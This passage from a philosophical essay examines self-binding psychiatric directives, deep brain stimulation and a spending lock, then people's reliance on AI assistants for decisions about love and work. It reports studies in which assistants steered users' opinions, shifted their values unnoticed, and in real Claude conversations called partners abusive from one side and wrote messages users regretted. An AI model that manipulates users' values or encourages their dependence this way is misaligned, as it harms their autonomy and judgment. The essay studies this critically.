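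People write such directives to get treatment early, but each additional safeguard takes time. A judge can order compulsory care on the same general criteria for someone who never wrote a directive, so Eva mainly gains a say in when it starts, what it involves and how long it lasts. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few Dutch patients have completed a directive and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* finds more generally that Dutch rules meant to enhance patients' autonomy also create more bureaucracy for them.

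### What people with bipolar disorder think

In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK invited the 20,134 people on its mailing list to take an online survey about planning their care in advance. Gergel and colleagues analysed answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. When asked whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 77% answered definitely or probably yes, 13% neither yes nor no, and 10% probably or definitely no.

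The survey then asked people to explain their views, and 565 gave reasons the researchers could use. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, a higher share than in the survey overall because people with no firm view seldom gave a reason. Among these supporters, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking, so most wanted a directive mainly because they didn't trust the decisions they make during an episode. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk (13%), or gains such as autonomy and empowerment (8%). One supporter who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

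Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the plan. Two in five thought a person's views when unwell can still be valid, and the same share feared for their rights or self-respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another said that mania made them happy and productive, that they did far more damage when depressed, and that they could never convince a psychiatrist to treat only the depression. A few worried instead that a directive would prevent doctors from using their judgment in a crisis.

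Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who explained their views were mostly well-educated white British women. Respondents read that "some people think" the idea is a good one. They were asked only about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, with no mention of force. Still, 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained, so many knew what such a plan could involve. Detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%).

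Even with a perfect sample, the survey would mainly show what people think about binding their later selves before the binding takes effect, because most respondents were presumably fairly well when they answered. One supporter agreed, looking back, that staff should follow the views she held when well, but said she had seen things very differently while she was detained. The 77% is good evidence that many people want this option, but it can't settle whether Eva's doctors should follow her wishes from last summer or her wishes in March.

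### The patient who chose with his stimulator off

Eva's episode will pass, and then she can say what she thinks of her treatment. In 2004, Leentjens and co-authors described a sixty-two-year-old Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease who had no such prospect. Surgeons had implanted a deep brain stimulator, which sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. It relieved his physical symptoms, but he became permanently manic, and medication didn't help. His doctors considered him incompetent while the stimulator was on, but when it was off he could think clearly and was severely disabled.

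The doctors turned off the stimulator and asked the patient what he wanted. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital, mobile and manic, rather than in a nursing home, clear-headed and hardly able to move.

If competence determines which of the man's choices should be followed, it is the one he made with the stimulator off. But he then chose a life in which he would no longer be competent to choose. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses two earlier readings of the case. The philosopher Walter Glannon found it paradoxical that an autonomous decision to accept treatment would remove the man's capacity to decide later whether to continue it. Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt authentic with the stimulator on and alienated with it off. Richter objects that this is speculation, because only the patient's own testimony could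 show it.

A simpler explanation is that he wanted to be able to move. Both options meant losing some autonomy. In the nursing home he would have kept the final say over his life but been able to do very little, while in the hospital he could do more but no longer had the final say. It is hard to call either choice a mistake. His illness left him no good option, but that alone doesn't make his consent invalid.

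His choice is still harder to defend than Eva's. She gives up control for a few weeks to regain the ability to exercise it, whereas he gave it up to enter a state in which he can't. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery seems to apply, because the man's staying in the hospital is no evidence that he still wants to be there. But his doctors can turn the stimulator off and ask him again, perhaps once a year, which nobody can do for Eva. He would be miserable for some hours, and he might resist the review while manic, so the doctors should get his agreement to these reviews when he first chooses. If he refused any review, his choice would be much closer to the slavery contract Mill objected to.

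Suppose a stimulator changes a patient's personality but leaves him competent. He treats everyone badly and feels entirely himself. Before the operation, he asked his doctors to remove the device if this happened. Richter thinks advance instructions could help with untreatable mania, but that removing the device in this case would be far too intrusive. This seems right, and it suggests that an earlier self may decide for a later one who can't, but may not overrule a competent later self just because his values have changed.

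### What a brain device may control

Brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to a technical system. Richter uses the term broadly enough to include deep brain stimulators, asks how much control patients may delegate to them, and distinguishes three levels of control. At the operational level, the device selects the means to a given end. At the strategic level, it selects or ranks ends within a wider framework of goals. The moral level involves recognising principles as reasons for one's actions, which no device can take over.

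Richter considers delegating the first two levels acceptable if this preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. A device that helps a paralysed woman select letters works at the operational level, because she still decides what to write. Strategic control needs more safeguards. The patient must be able to understand, assess, challenge and interrupt what the device is doing.

Cora, a fictional patient Richter borrows from Schönau and colleagues, shows why these safeguards are hard to provide. Her stimulator records her brain activity and automatically treats her depression. At a funeral it may lift her mood when she would rather be sad, because it has no information about where she is. She could approve each adjustment herself, but that would be impractical several times a day, and a depressed person may not be willing to turn the treatment on.

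Richter also discusses an implant that predicts epileptic seizures. It should act at once when there is no time to think, but the patient should be able to override it when she has enough information to decide well, and to switch it off at any time. With an off switch, Cora faces the same problem as Eva. She would be right to switch the stimulator off for the funeral, but if she switches it off because she has come to believe that she deserves no help, she loses the treatment when she most needs it. Unlike most delegates, the stimulator also affects the mood in which she decides whether to keep using it. Kellmeyer and colleagues, whom Richter quotes, note that criteria for when a person should override a medical device, and when the device should override the person, "remain to be developed".

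Cora could settle part of this herself while she is well. She might set the switch to work immediately for up to three hours, and to require a conversation with her doctor for anything longer. Three hours would cover the funeral, and the conversation would give her doctor a chance to notice if she was becoming ill.

### Testing the arguments on a spending lock

Eva's case combines illness, physical force and high stakes, so it can be hard to tell which of these an argument depends on. Leo's case is milder. He is healthy, but he buys expensive things late at night and regrets them. He sets his banking app to block any payment over €200 and to lift that limit only three days after he asks. On Monday, at one in the morning, he finds a guitar for €900. He tells the app to lift the limit, but it stays in place until Thursday.

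The main argument for siding with the earlier self is that Eva could understand and weigh the relevant facts last summer and now she can't, so her refusal isn't the kind of decision that sovereignty protects. Most people in the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to take this for granted. They described a distinct shift in their thinking, and only twelve worried about whether doctors could be sure a patient had lost capacity before applying the directive. Others have found the shift less clear, including one respondent who had sometimes been unwell and still perfectly able to decide. Timing also poses a dilemma, because the earlier the doctors step in, the more harm they can prevent but the less certain they can be that Eva has lost capacity.

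Leo clearly still has decision-making capacity. He is tired, but he knows what the guitar costs and how buying it would affect his savings. The capacity argument therefore gives him no reason to accept the lock, yet few people would say the lock violates his autonomy. So a person can sometimes bind a later self who is still competent, and something besides capacity must explain why.

Stable core values are the obvious candidate. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* observes that people in manic or psychotic episodes sometimes act against their deeply held values. Eva has cared about staying out of debt for twenty years, while her interest in hotels began four days ago. Leo has wanted a flat of his own for years, and the lock protects the money he is saving for it. But if he gave up music at twenty-five to please his father, and the guitar is the first sign that he wants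 it back, his older plan may not really be his. How long someone has held a value is evidence of how much it matters to them, but people also keep up habits for decades without caring about them. The app has no information about any of this, and a friend might not guess it either.

Eva's present claim to sovereignty counts against following the directive. Her doctors would be treating her body in March, and she would feel the needle then, not last summer when she signed. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. According to Gergel and colleagues, it rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish all involuntary treatment, but it also supports advance planning. Those last two positions are hard to reconcile in Eva's case, because she planned in advance to be treated involuntarily.

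It is implausible that sovereignty always belongs to the person at the present moment, because part of running one's own affairs is making arrangements that last. If it did, Leo's app would wrong him by making him wait, and a bank would wrong a customer by refusing to pay out a fixed-term deposit early. But the argument for present sovereignty is much stronger against some ways of enforcing an arrangement than others. The app only declines to make a payment. If Leo had hired a man to hold him down whenever he reached for his card, his shouting "Let go!" would matter much more. This bears on Eva's case because her doctors may have to hold her down.

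The later self may also have changed her values. This is unlikely over four sleepless days but would be quite normal over ten years, and several people in the survey worried that a directive would go out of date. An expiry date solves most of this problem. Leo's three days are long enough for an urge to pass and short enough that he loses little if he really has changed his mind. A ten-year lock could leave him saving for a flat he no longer wanted.

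Eva's doctors might hope she will thank them afterwards. In a small body of research that Gergel and colleagues cite, a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. Such approval is good evidence if it matches what the patient believed before she fell ill, as it would for Eva. It is much weaker evidence if the treatment may have produced it, since a man whose stimulator keeps him elated, for example, might approve of almost anything done to him.

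Finally, other people can abuse a binding promise. Relatives might press Eva to sign, or a doctor might apply the directive when she is only being difficult. One opponent in the survey had a very controlling family and was afraid of being committed to a plan forever. Only four of the 565 respondents raised undue influence, but people under such influence may not recognise it. The Dutch requirement to involve an independent assessor, a second psychiatrist and a judge is a reasonable response.

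Leo's lock would be open to abuse if his girlfriend had talked him into it and kept the only code, or if the bank profited from money he couldn't spend. With a fixed rule, nobody judges whether he "really" needs something. But the rule also applies in emergencies. If his sister is stranded abroad and needs a €600 ticket tonight, the app will block the payment. He could let a friend lift the limit, but then he would have to trust the friend.

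### When a person may waive revocation

The power to revoke a delegation is better treated as a default than as a strict requirement. Every delegator has it unless she gives it up, and she can give it up only within limits. If a delegation were valid only while the delegator could revoke it, Eva's directive would be void exactly when she needed it, and Leo's lock would fail because he can't lift it on the night he wants the guitar. Dropping the requirement altogether would be worse, because John could hold Sarah to an endless agreement to let him do her shopping.

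The most important limit is time. Eva suspends her power to revoke the directive only for the length of an episode, and she can withdraw the directive whenever she is competent. The periodic reviews would set a similar limit for the Dutch patient.

She also needs better information than an ordinary delegator, because she can't correct a mistake as soon as she notices it. Eva has been through mania and knows what the ward is like. Someone diagnosed last week who has read a leaflet about hospital treatment knows much less, and should perhaps begin with a directive that lasts six months. The scope also has to be narrow, because "Do whatever you think best when I'm ill" gives doctors far too much power over a person who can't take it back. Someone with nothing to gain should check that the trigger has occurred.

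How easy it should be to revoke a directive depends on what happens if the person revokes it by mistake. In Germany, people can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect this even after committing them to hospital, but a patient can withdraw the refusal without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because the refusal exposes her to a high risk, and withdrawing it only means that she accepts care. If a Dutch patient could withdraw her directive as easily, refusing treatment would cancel the directive she wrote to overcome that refusal. In Switzerland, once doctors have committed a patient against her will, they must consider her directive but don't have to follow it, so Eva couldn't bind them to her wishes.

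The limits should be much stricter for people who remain competent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that doctors would enforce even though the patient would most likely still be legally competent. Leo's lock is acceptable even though he is competent, because it lasts three days and only withholds a payment. A contract that let doctors detain and medicate him over his competent refusal would go far beyond that, even if he had signed it as carefully.

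## Relying on an assistant for decisions about love, work and morals

Eva and Leo knew that they were limiting their later selves, but people can also give up a lot of control one question at a time, without deciding to. Iris manages a team at an insurance company and has lived with Jonas for six years. One evening she describes their latest argument to an AI assistant and asks whether she should leave him. The assistant answers that Jonas is emotionally unavailable and that she deserves better. She asks it to write the message to Jonas and sends it unchanged.

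Iris asked for everything the assistant did. Nobody threatened or tricked her, and she could have closed the app at any point. She took advice on whether to leave and delegated only the wording, so she kept the final say. Someone who cares only about sovereignty will see little wrong here. Her autonomy may still have suffered if the assistant gave her a false picture of Jonas, if it changed what she wants from a relationship without her noticing, or if years of asking such questions have left her unable to tell good advice from bad.

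Many people trust this kind of advice. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which people rated language models' answers to moral questions as more trustworthy and reliable than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York Times ethics columnist. In August 2025, however, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should help a user who asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" think the question through instead of answering it. Vice's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* welcomed the change.

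### Danaher's replies to the critics of outsourcing

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the ethicist John Danaher treats using an assistant as outsourcing a mental task. He considers the objections that outsourcing weakens people's minds, undermines their autonomy, and damages their relations with others. He thinks none of them is a decisive reason to avoid assistants, but he uses each to work out when people should be careful.

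The writer Nicholas Carr makes the first objection. In 1911, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilization advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them, because this saves thought for when it matters. Carr replies that people who stop thinking about small things may lose the ability to think about large ones. He cites an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues, in which people solved a logic puzzle using software that either showed them the allowed moves or gave no help. People who saw the moves were faster at first, but those without help later solved the puzzles more efficiently and, eight months afterwards, better remembered how to solve them.

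Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they outsource, but he doubts that this always matters. His bank's software now tracks his spending, and he saves more money than he did when he kept count himself. He never enjoyed budgeting and wanted only the result. He would lose more by outsourcing a task that he values for its own sake, such as reading philosophy, or one that he might suddenly have to do alone. He adds that assistants may help people who are short of money or time, because scarcity takes up so much of their attention that they think less well about everything else.

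On this view, Iris can safely let an assistant handle her expense claims. Working out what she feels about Jonas is different, because she wants to understand her own life as well as judge it correctly.

The second objection is that relying on assistants threatens autonomy. David Krakauer distinguishes tools that train a person's ability, as an abacus does, from tools that replace it, as a calculator does. He fears that assistants will make people too lazy to choose. Evgeny Morozov writes of "invisible barbed wire" that confines people to options they did not choose while they believe they are free. Danaher tests these fears against Raz's three conditions for autonomous choice: the person chooses for reasons she can understand, has an adequate range of options, and is free from coercion and manipulation.

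He thinks assistants can usually meet the first two. Iris may not know how the software reached its answer, but she can understand her own reasons for relying on it. And by filtering thousands of films or hotels, an assistant can make a person's options manageable. He worries more about manipulation, especially what Karen Yeung calls hypernudging, in which software constantly adjusts a person's options to fit what it has learned about her. He replies that nobody forms their preferences entirely on their own, that churches once had enormous influence over ordinary people's choices, and that a few well-known companies are relatively easy to hold to account. People can also stop using an assistant, and he thinks each person is the best judge of whether a choice has made her happy.

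The comparison with churches shows that outside influence alone doesn't destroy autonomy. But Iris's sister could hear the same sermon and dispute it, while she doesn't hear what the assistant tells Iris. The appeal to happiness is weaker, because if the assistant has changed what makes Iris happy, we can't use her happiness to judge whether the change was good.

The third objection comes from Evan Selinger, who criticised apps that automatically send affectionate messages to a user's partner. He thinks the apps are deceptive, and that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher answers that someone can sincerely write three loving messages on Monday and schedule them for the week. He takes the point about attention more seriously, but notes that people also say "I love you" back without thinking. Critics who condemn the app need to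 either explain why the unthinking reply is different or say that thoughtlessness is bad in both cases.

Jonas may well feel insulted that software wrote the message ending his six-year relationship with Iris. His complaint is about how she treated him. Her autonomy is at stake only if the message failed to express what she meant.

Danaher was writing about assistants that mostly made recommendations, so he could say that people still chose whether to act. His reassurances are less convincing for an agent that can read months of Iris's messages, tell her what they mean, draft her reply and send it. Iris had only two options, to stay or to leave, so she didn't need an assistant to relieve an overload of choices. Danaher imagined dictating his own affectionate messages, but Iris didn't supply the words or, perhaps, the reasons. His budgeting software only does budgets, whereas Iris uses one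 assistant for her expenses, her team and her relationship, so nothing marks when she moves from a chore to a decision she should make herself.

### Competence and values within one domain

A person can lose autonomy in one part of her life and keep it in the others. Buijsman and colleagues therefore study autonomy within a domain, such as medicine or finance. They divide it into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in that domain, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences about it that are really one's own. They write mainly about professionals who use software that suggests decisions.

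Iris used to write good yearly appraisals of her team because she knew who had quietly rescued a project. Now the assistant drafts them from emails and sales figures. Her competence suffers immediately if she can't tell which drafts are wrong. A radiologist who sees that a patient moved during a scan knows to distrust the image, but an unfair appraisal may read as smoothly as a fair one. Buijsman and colleagues think that without such warning signs, people lose track of when to rely on the software and when to question it. They call this a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

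Competence can also decline over years. In earlier research, financial professionals who relied more on decision software reported knowing less about their customers and about how to work without it. Auditors who had mostly worked with support systems did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Students who reviewed each other's work with an AI tool gave specific, relevant suggestions, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once researchers removed the tool. This study didn't follow the students for long, so it shows dependence on the tool more clearly than any loss of skill.

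Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Participants tended to write in line with the assistant's bias, and their opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error as the AI when they later worked without it.

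Buijsman and colleagues infer that many small shifts of this kind could add up to values that conflict with a person's deepest commitments. They hold that, at a minimum, a person must in principle be able to become aware of a change in her values, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They consider such hidden changes worse than lost skills. A person can sometimes recover a skill by working without the software, but she may never notice that her values have changed, and if she does, she still has to decide which values are hers. The experiments don't show changes nearly this deep, since they measured opinions and errors shortly after a single session.

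Love, like a profession, involves skills, such as recognising that one is angry about work and not about the dishes. Mistakes in love are also very hard to notice. An employee may complain about an unfair appraisal, but if Iris gave up on Jonas because of an assistant's bad advice, she will never see what their years together would have been like.

### When the assistant shapes the values it serves

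A delegate can improve accord by changing what it does or by changing what the delegator values. Suppose we could score how much Iris values independence over closeness on a scale from 0 to 10, and she starts at 4. The assistant gives advice that would suit someone at 7, so the gap is 3 points and accord is poor. After a year of conversations, Iris has moved to 7. The gap is now zero, so accord is perfect by the working test, although the assistant's advice has not changed.

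This makes the test circular, because we are judging whether the assistant respects Iris's values by using values that it produced. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a related danger, in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences while it seems to serve their wishes. A commercial motive makes this more likely. If the company earns more when Iris talks to the assistant every evening, it profits if she becomes someone who confides in nobody else.

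*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that a delegate can also make it harder for a person to reconsider a goal without changing the goal itself. Suppose Iris tells her assistant she wants a promotion. The assistant fills her calendar with courses and networking, leaving her no free evening to consider whether she still wants the promotion.

People's values can shift even when nobody wants them to and the assistant gives no advice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which made no recommendations and left the decision to them. In all three groups, people's priorities moved on average in the same direction, towards a more personal focus. Participants rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings did not reveal the shift. The shift was temporary, and the dilemmas were not the participants'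 own. The finding is still a problem for OpenAI's approach, because even an assistant that only asks Iris questions chooses which ones to ask.

The simplest fix is to measure accord against the values Iris had before she started using the assistant. The assistant then can't gain her approval by changing her values, but the measure also ignores any later change in them. People rightly change their minds about love, sometimes because of what somebody said to them. If Iris is tired of being jealous and asks the assistant to help her get over it, she authorised the influence before it began, and it would be perverse to require the assistant to keep acting on her jealousy.

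### Whether later endorsement settles it

Perhaps a change in values is acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports what happened when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end. This standard is appealing because Iris may cry for a month and later be glad that she left, and an assistant that considered only how she felt that month would misjudge her.

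But by the time Iris looks back, her score is 7. She judges the break-up by the values that the assistant gave her, so she approves. The test would catch an assistant that left her full of regret, but not one that changed her so thoroughly that she approved. Unlike any later thanks from Eva, Iris's approval doesn't match what she believed beforehand.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, that they should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. Suppose that in five years Iris would be equally glad whether she had left Jonas or stayed and had children with him. She would then endorse whichever advice she got. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for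 a different test for such cases.

Requiring both the earlier and the later Iris to approve would avoid some of these problems, but it is too strict. By that standard, a friend who slowly and honestly talked a woman out of her contempt for poor people would have done wrong, because her earlier self would have objected.

A better requirement concerns how Iris reflects on the change. Her endorsement counts for more if she knows the assistant influenced her, thinks it over with help the assistant didn't supply, and would have accepted the change had she noticed it happening. Suppose she spends a month without the assistant, reads her old diaries and talks to her sister, who has known Jonas for six years. We have good reason to believe her if she still thinks she was giving up too much for him, and reason to doubt her if she can only repeat the assistant's phrases and feels uneasy when her sister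 asks what they mean. This is close to Christman's historical account of what makes a desire a person's own.

A check on the assistant's influence has to be free of that influence, but not of every other. Iris's sister influences her too, and her parents shaped the standards by which she reflects, but Danaher is right that nobody has values free of all influence. A shopkeeper who doubts his scales can test them with weights from another maker without first proving that those weights are perfect. The requirement is harder to meet if Iris's sister, friends and therapist all consult the same assistant.

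So accord needs a limit. A value that the delegate instilled shouldn't count in the delegate's favour until the person has asked for the change or endorsed it after reflecting independently. This limit is hard to apply, because Iris rarely knows where a value came from. It gives her a reason to keep some sources of advice independent of the assistant, and the company a reason not to discourage that.

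### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers have begun to look for these effects in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers work. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

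Transcripts can't show most of this, so the team mainly measured the potential for it. One model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

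Some of the conversations closely resemble Iris's. Users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In other conversations, Claude called partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing only one side, and users ended relationships on that basis. The team also looked for signs of actual harm and found users acting against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, roughly 270 in the sample. Many of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached and regretted it at once, making comments like "It wasn't me."

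The raters scored a conversation's disempowerment potential as severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. This measures how much someone delegates, not whether the results suit her. A woman whose assistant writes exactly what she means, every day, could get the same score as one whose assistant is ruining her marriage. Sharma and colleagues accept this, comparing the assistant to a doctor, who has great potential to disempower a patient but usually doesn't. They say that deference is not in itself disempowering. Their definition also leaves out sovereignty, so Iris would not count as disempowered if someone took a decision away from her and made it exactly in line with her values.

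They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Conversations in which a user had apparently come to believe something false were also rated above average, but those with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values were rated much lower. Ratings therefore don't seem to reveal false beliefs that users still hold, though they can reflect regret that users already feel.

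Iris may rate an answer highly for at least two reasons. She may like it because she can't see what is wrong with it, or she may really want someone else to decide and be content with that. A company can't distinguish these reasons from ratings alone, and it would be a mistake to train an assistant as if it could. The team tested one model of human preferences that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers that this model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

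Regret is better evidence, but it is ambiguous too. If Iris writes "I regretted it instantly" because Jonas has blocked her number, she may be unhappy with the result of a decision that was fully her own. "It wasn't me" is better evidence about autonomy. Many people who regret a message never go back to tell the assistant. The transcripts cover single conversations, so they can't show what happened the next day or whether a user's values changed over a year. The team found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. That is consistent with such changes being rare, but also with people not noticing them.

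Other measures have similar gaps. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) lowers an assistant's score for pressing or subtly steering a user to abandon a stated value. The score is useful for comparing assistants, but it doesn't measure what happens to the user. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who mostly studies collective decisions, suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. But if Iris overrides fewer of them each year, she may be losing her judgment or the advice may be getting better.

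A randomised trial could show whether an assistant changes what people value. Researchers could record what participants value, give only some of them an assistant for a year, and interview everyone afterwards. The trial would not settle whether a change was acceptable, because that depends on how the change came about.

### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed people about automating 45 everyday tasks. They were most willing to automate travel, followed closely by communication, which had a mean rating of 2.37 out of 4. In a quarter of the answers about communication, people wanted the AI to do the entire task. They were least willing to automate emotional support, with 32% of answers rejecting any automation and only 10% accepting full automation.

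A break-up message is both a communication task and an emotional matter. One of the communication tasks was drafting messages, emails or daily chat replies, and it didn't distinguish a note to a plumber from a message ending a relationship. Someone who opens an assistant to "write a message" may therefore happily hand over a task that she would have kept for herself if she had thought of it as an emotional matter.

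Most people also wanted options between doing a task themselves and handing it over entirely. The researchers sorted 2,156 written answers about how the AI should help. Of these, 66% included a request for support or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry something out, and about a quarter included both. For help with emotional distress, 92% wanted support or collaboration, which one participant described as having "a sounding board". For scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the AI simply to do it.

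The survey recorded what people want when they consider a task calmly and in advance, which is roughly what a valid delegation needs, but not what they do late at night after an argument. The scenarios were hypothetical, most participants used AI often, and on average fewer than 60 people judged each task. A survey also can't establish how much a person may safely delegate, since people can be wrong about which skills they will miss.

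### Whether good delegation undermines itself

Each of Iris's delegations might be valid, yet together they could still harm her. The assistant helps her well with a difficult email, so next time she asks sooner. She gets less practice, and her own attempts begin to look clumsy by comparison, which gives her more reason to ask. Bad advice would interrupt this cycle, because she would notice it and start thinking for herself again, but good advice lets it continue. After some years she can no longer tell whether the assistant's advice suits her, so she lacks the competence to delegate validly. Her early, valid delegations have helped make the later ones invalid, which is why Mateescu makes preserving practical capacities one of his conditions.

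Some evidence supports parts of this loop. In the survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate about 0.16 points more of it, other things being equal. But people who like delegating may have started using AI earlier. The research on auditors and students shows that practice matters, but not that anyone became unable to judge a delegate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and Iris catches 60% of its mistakes, so 2% of her decisions go wrong. Five years later the assistant is wrong only 3% of the time, but she catches only 10% of its mistakes, so 2.7% of her decisions go wrong and she is worse off even though the assistant has improved. If it improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time and she still catches 10% of its mistakes, the figure falls to 0.9%, which is lower than ever. A person who cares only about results should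 then be pleased. But Iris would be relying on the assistant to stay that good, and she would be slow to notice if it got worse.

But people have always let skills go, and often they were right to, because someone who insisted on keeping every skill would have no time to use the important ones. Sharma and colleagues mention sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Buijsman and colleagues think that a programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may lose nothing important if she produces better software with AI. Whitehead's point also applies to Iris's life outside work. If the assistant does her expenses and books the dentist, she may have an evening free to talk to Jonas, and that conversation will probably do more for her autonomy than another hour with her receipts.

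This reply is correct about many skills, and it fits the earlier point that delegating a decision can require less competence than making it. To show that delegation undermines itself, the critic has to show that Iris is losing the ability to judge her delegate, not only the ability to do the delegate's job.

The ability to do something is often separate from the ability to check the result. Iris can tell whether the house is warm without knowing how to repair a boiler, and she notices when GPS takes her to the wrong town even though she can't navigate by the stars. For this purpose, a skill is minor if she can check the result without it. Appraisals are harder to check, because seeing that a draft is unfair to a quiet colleague takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. In her relationship with Jonas, the two abilities are nearly the same, because she has to understand the relationship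 to tell whether advice about it is good. The same is true of many moral questions. If she asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's boyfriend is cheating, she will have no similarly simple way to check afterwards that the answer was right.

The argument about self-undermining delegation is therefore convincing for fairly few decisions, and it doesn't require Iris to make even those alone. People have always taken advice about love. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he tends to accept whatever it gives him. Iris could do the same by writing three clumsy sentences to Jonas before she asks for help. That would keep her in practice and leave a record of what she thought before the assistant answered, which she could show her sister or reread in a year.
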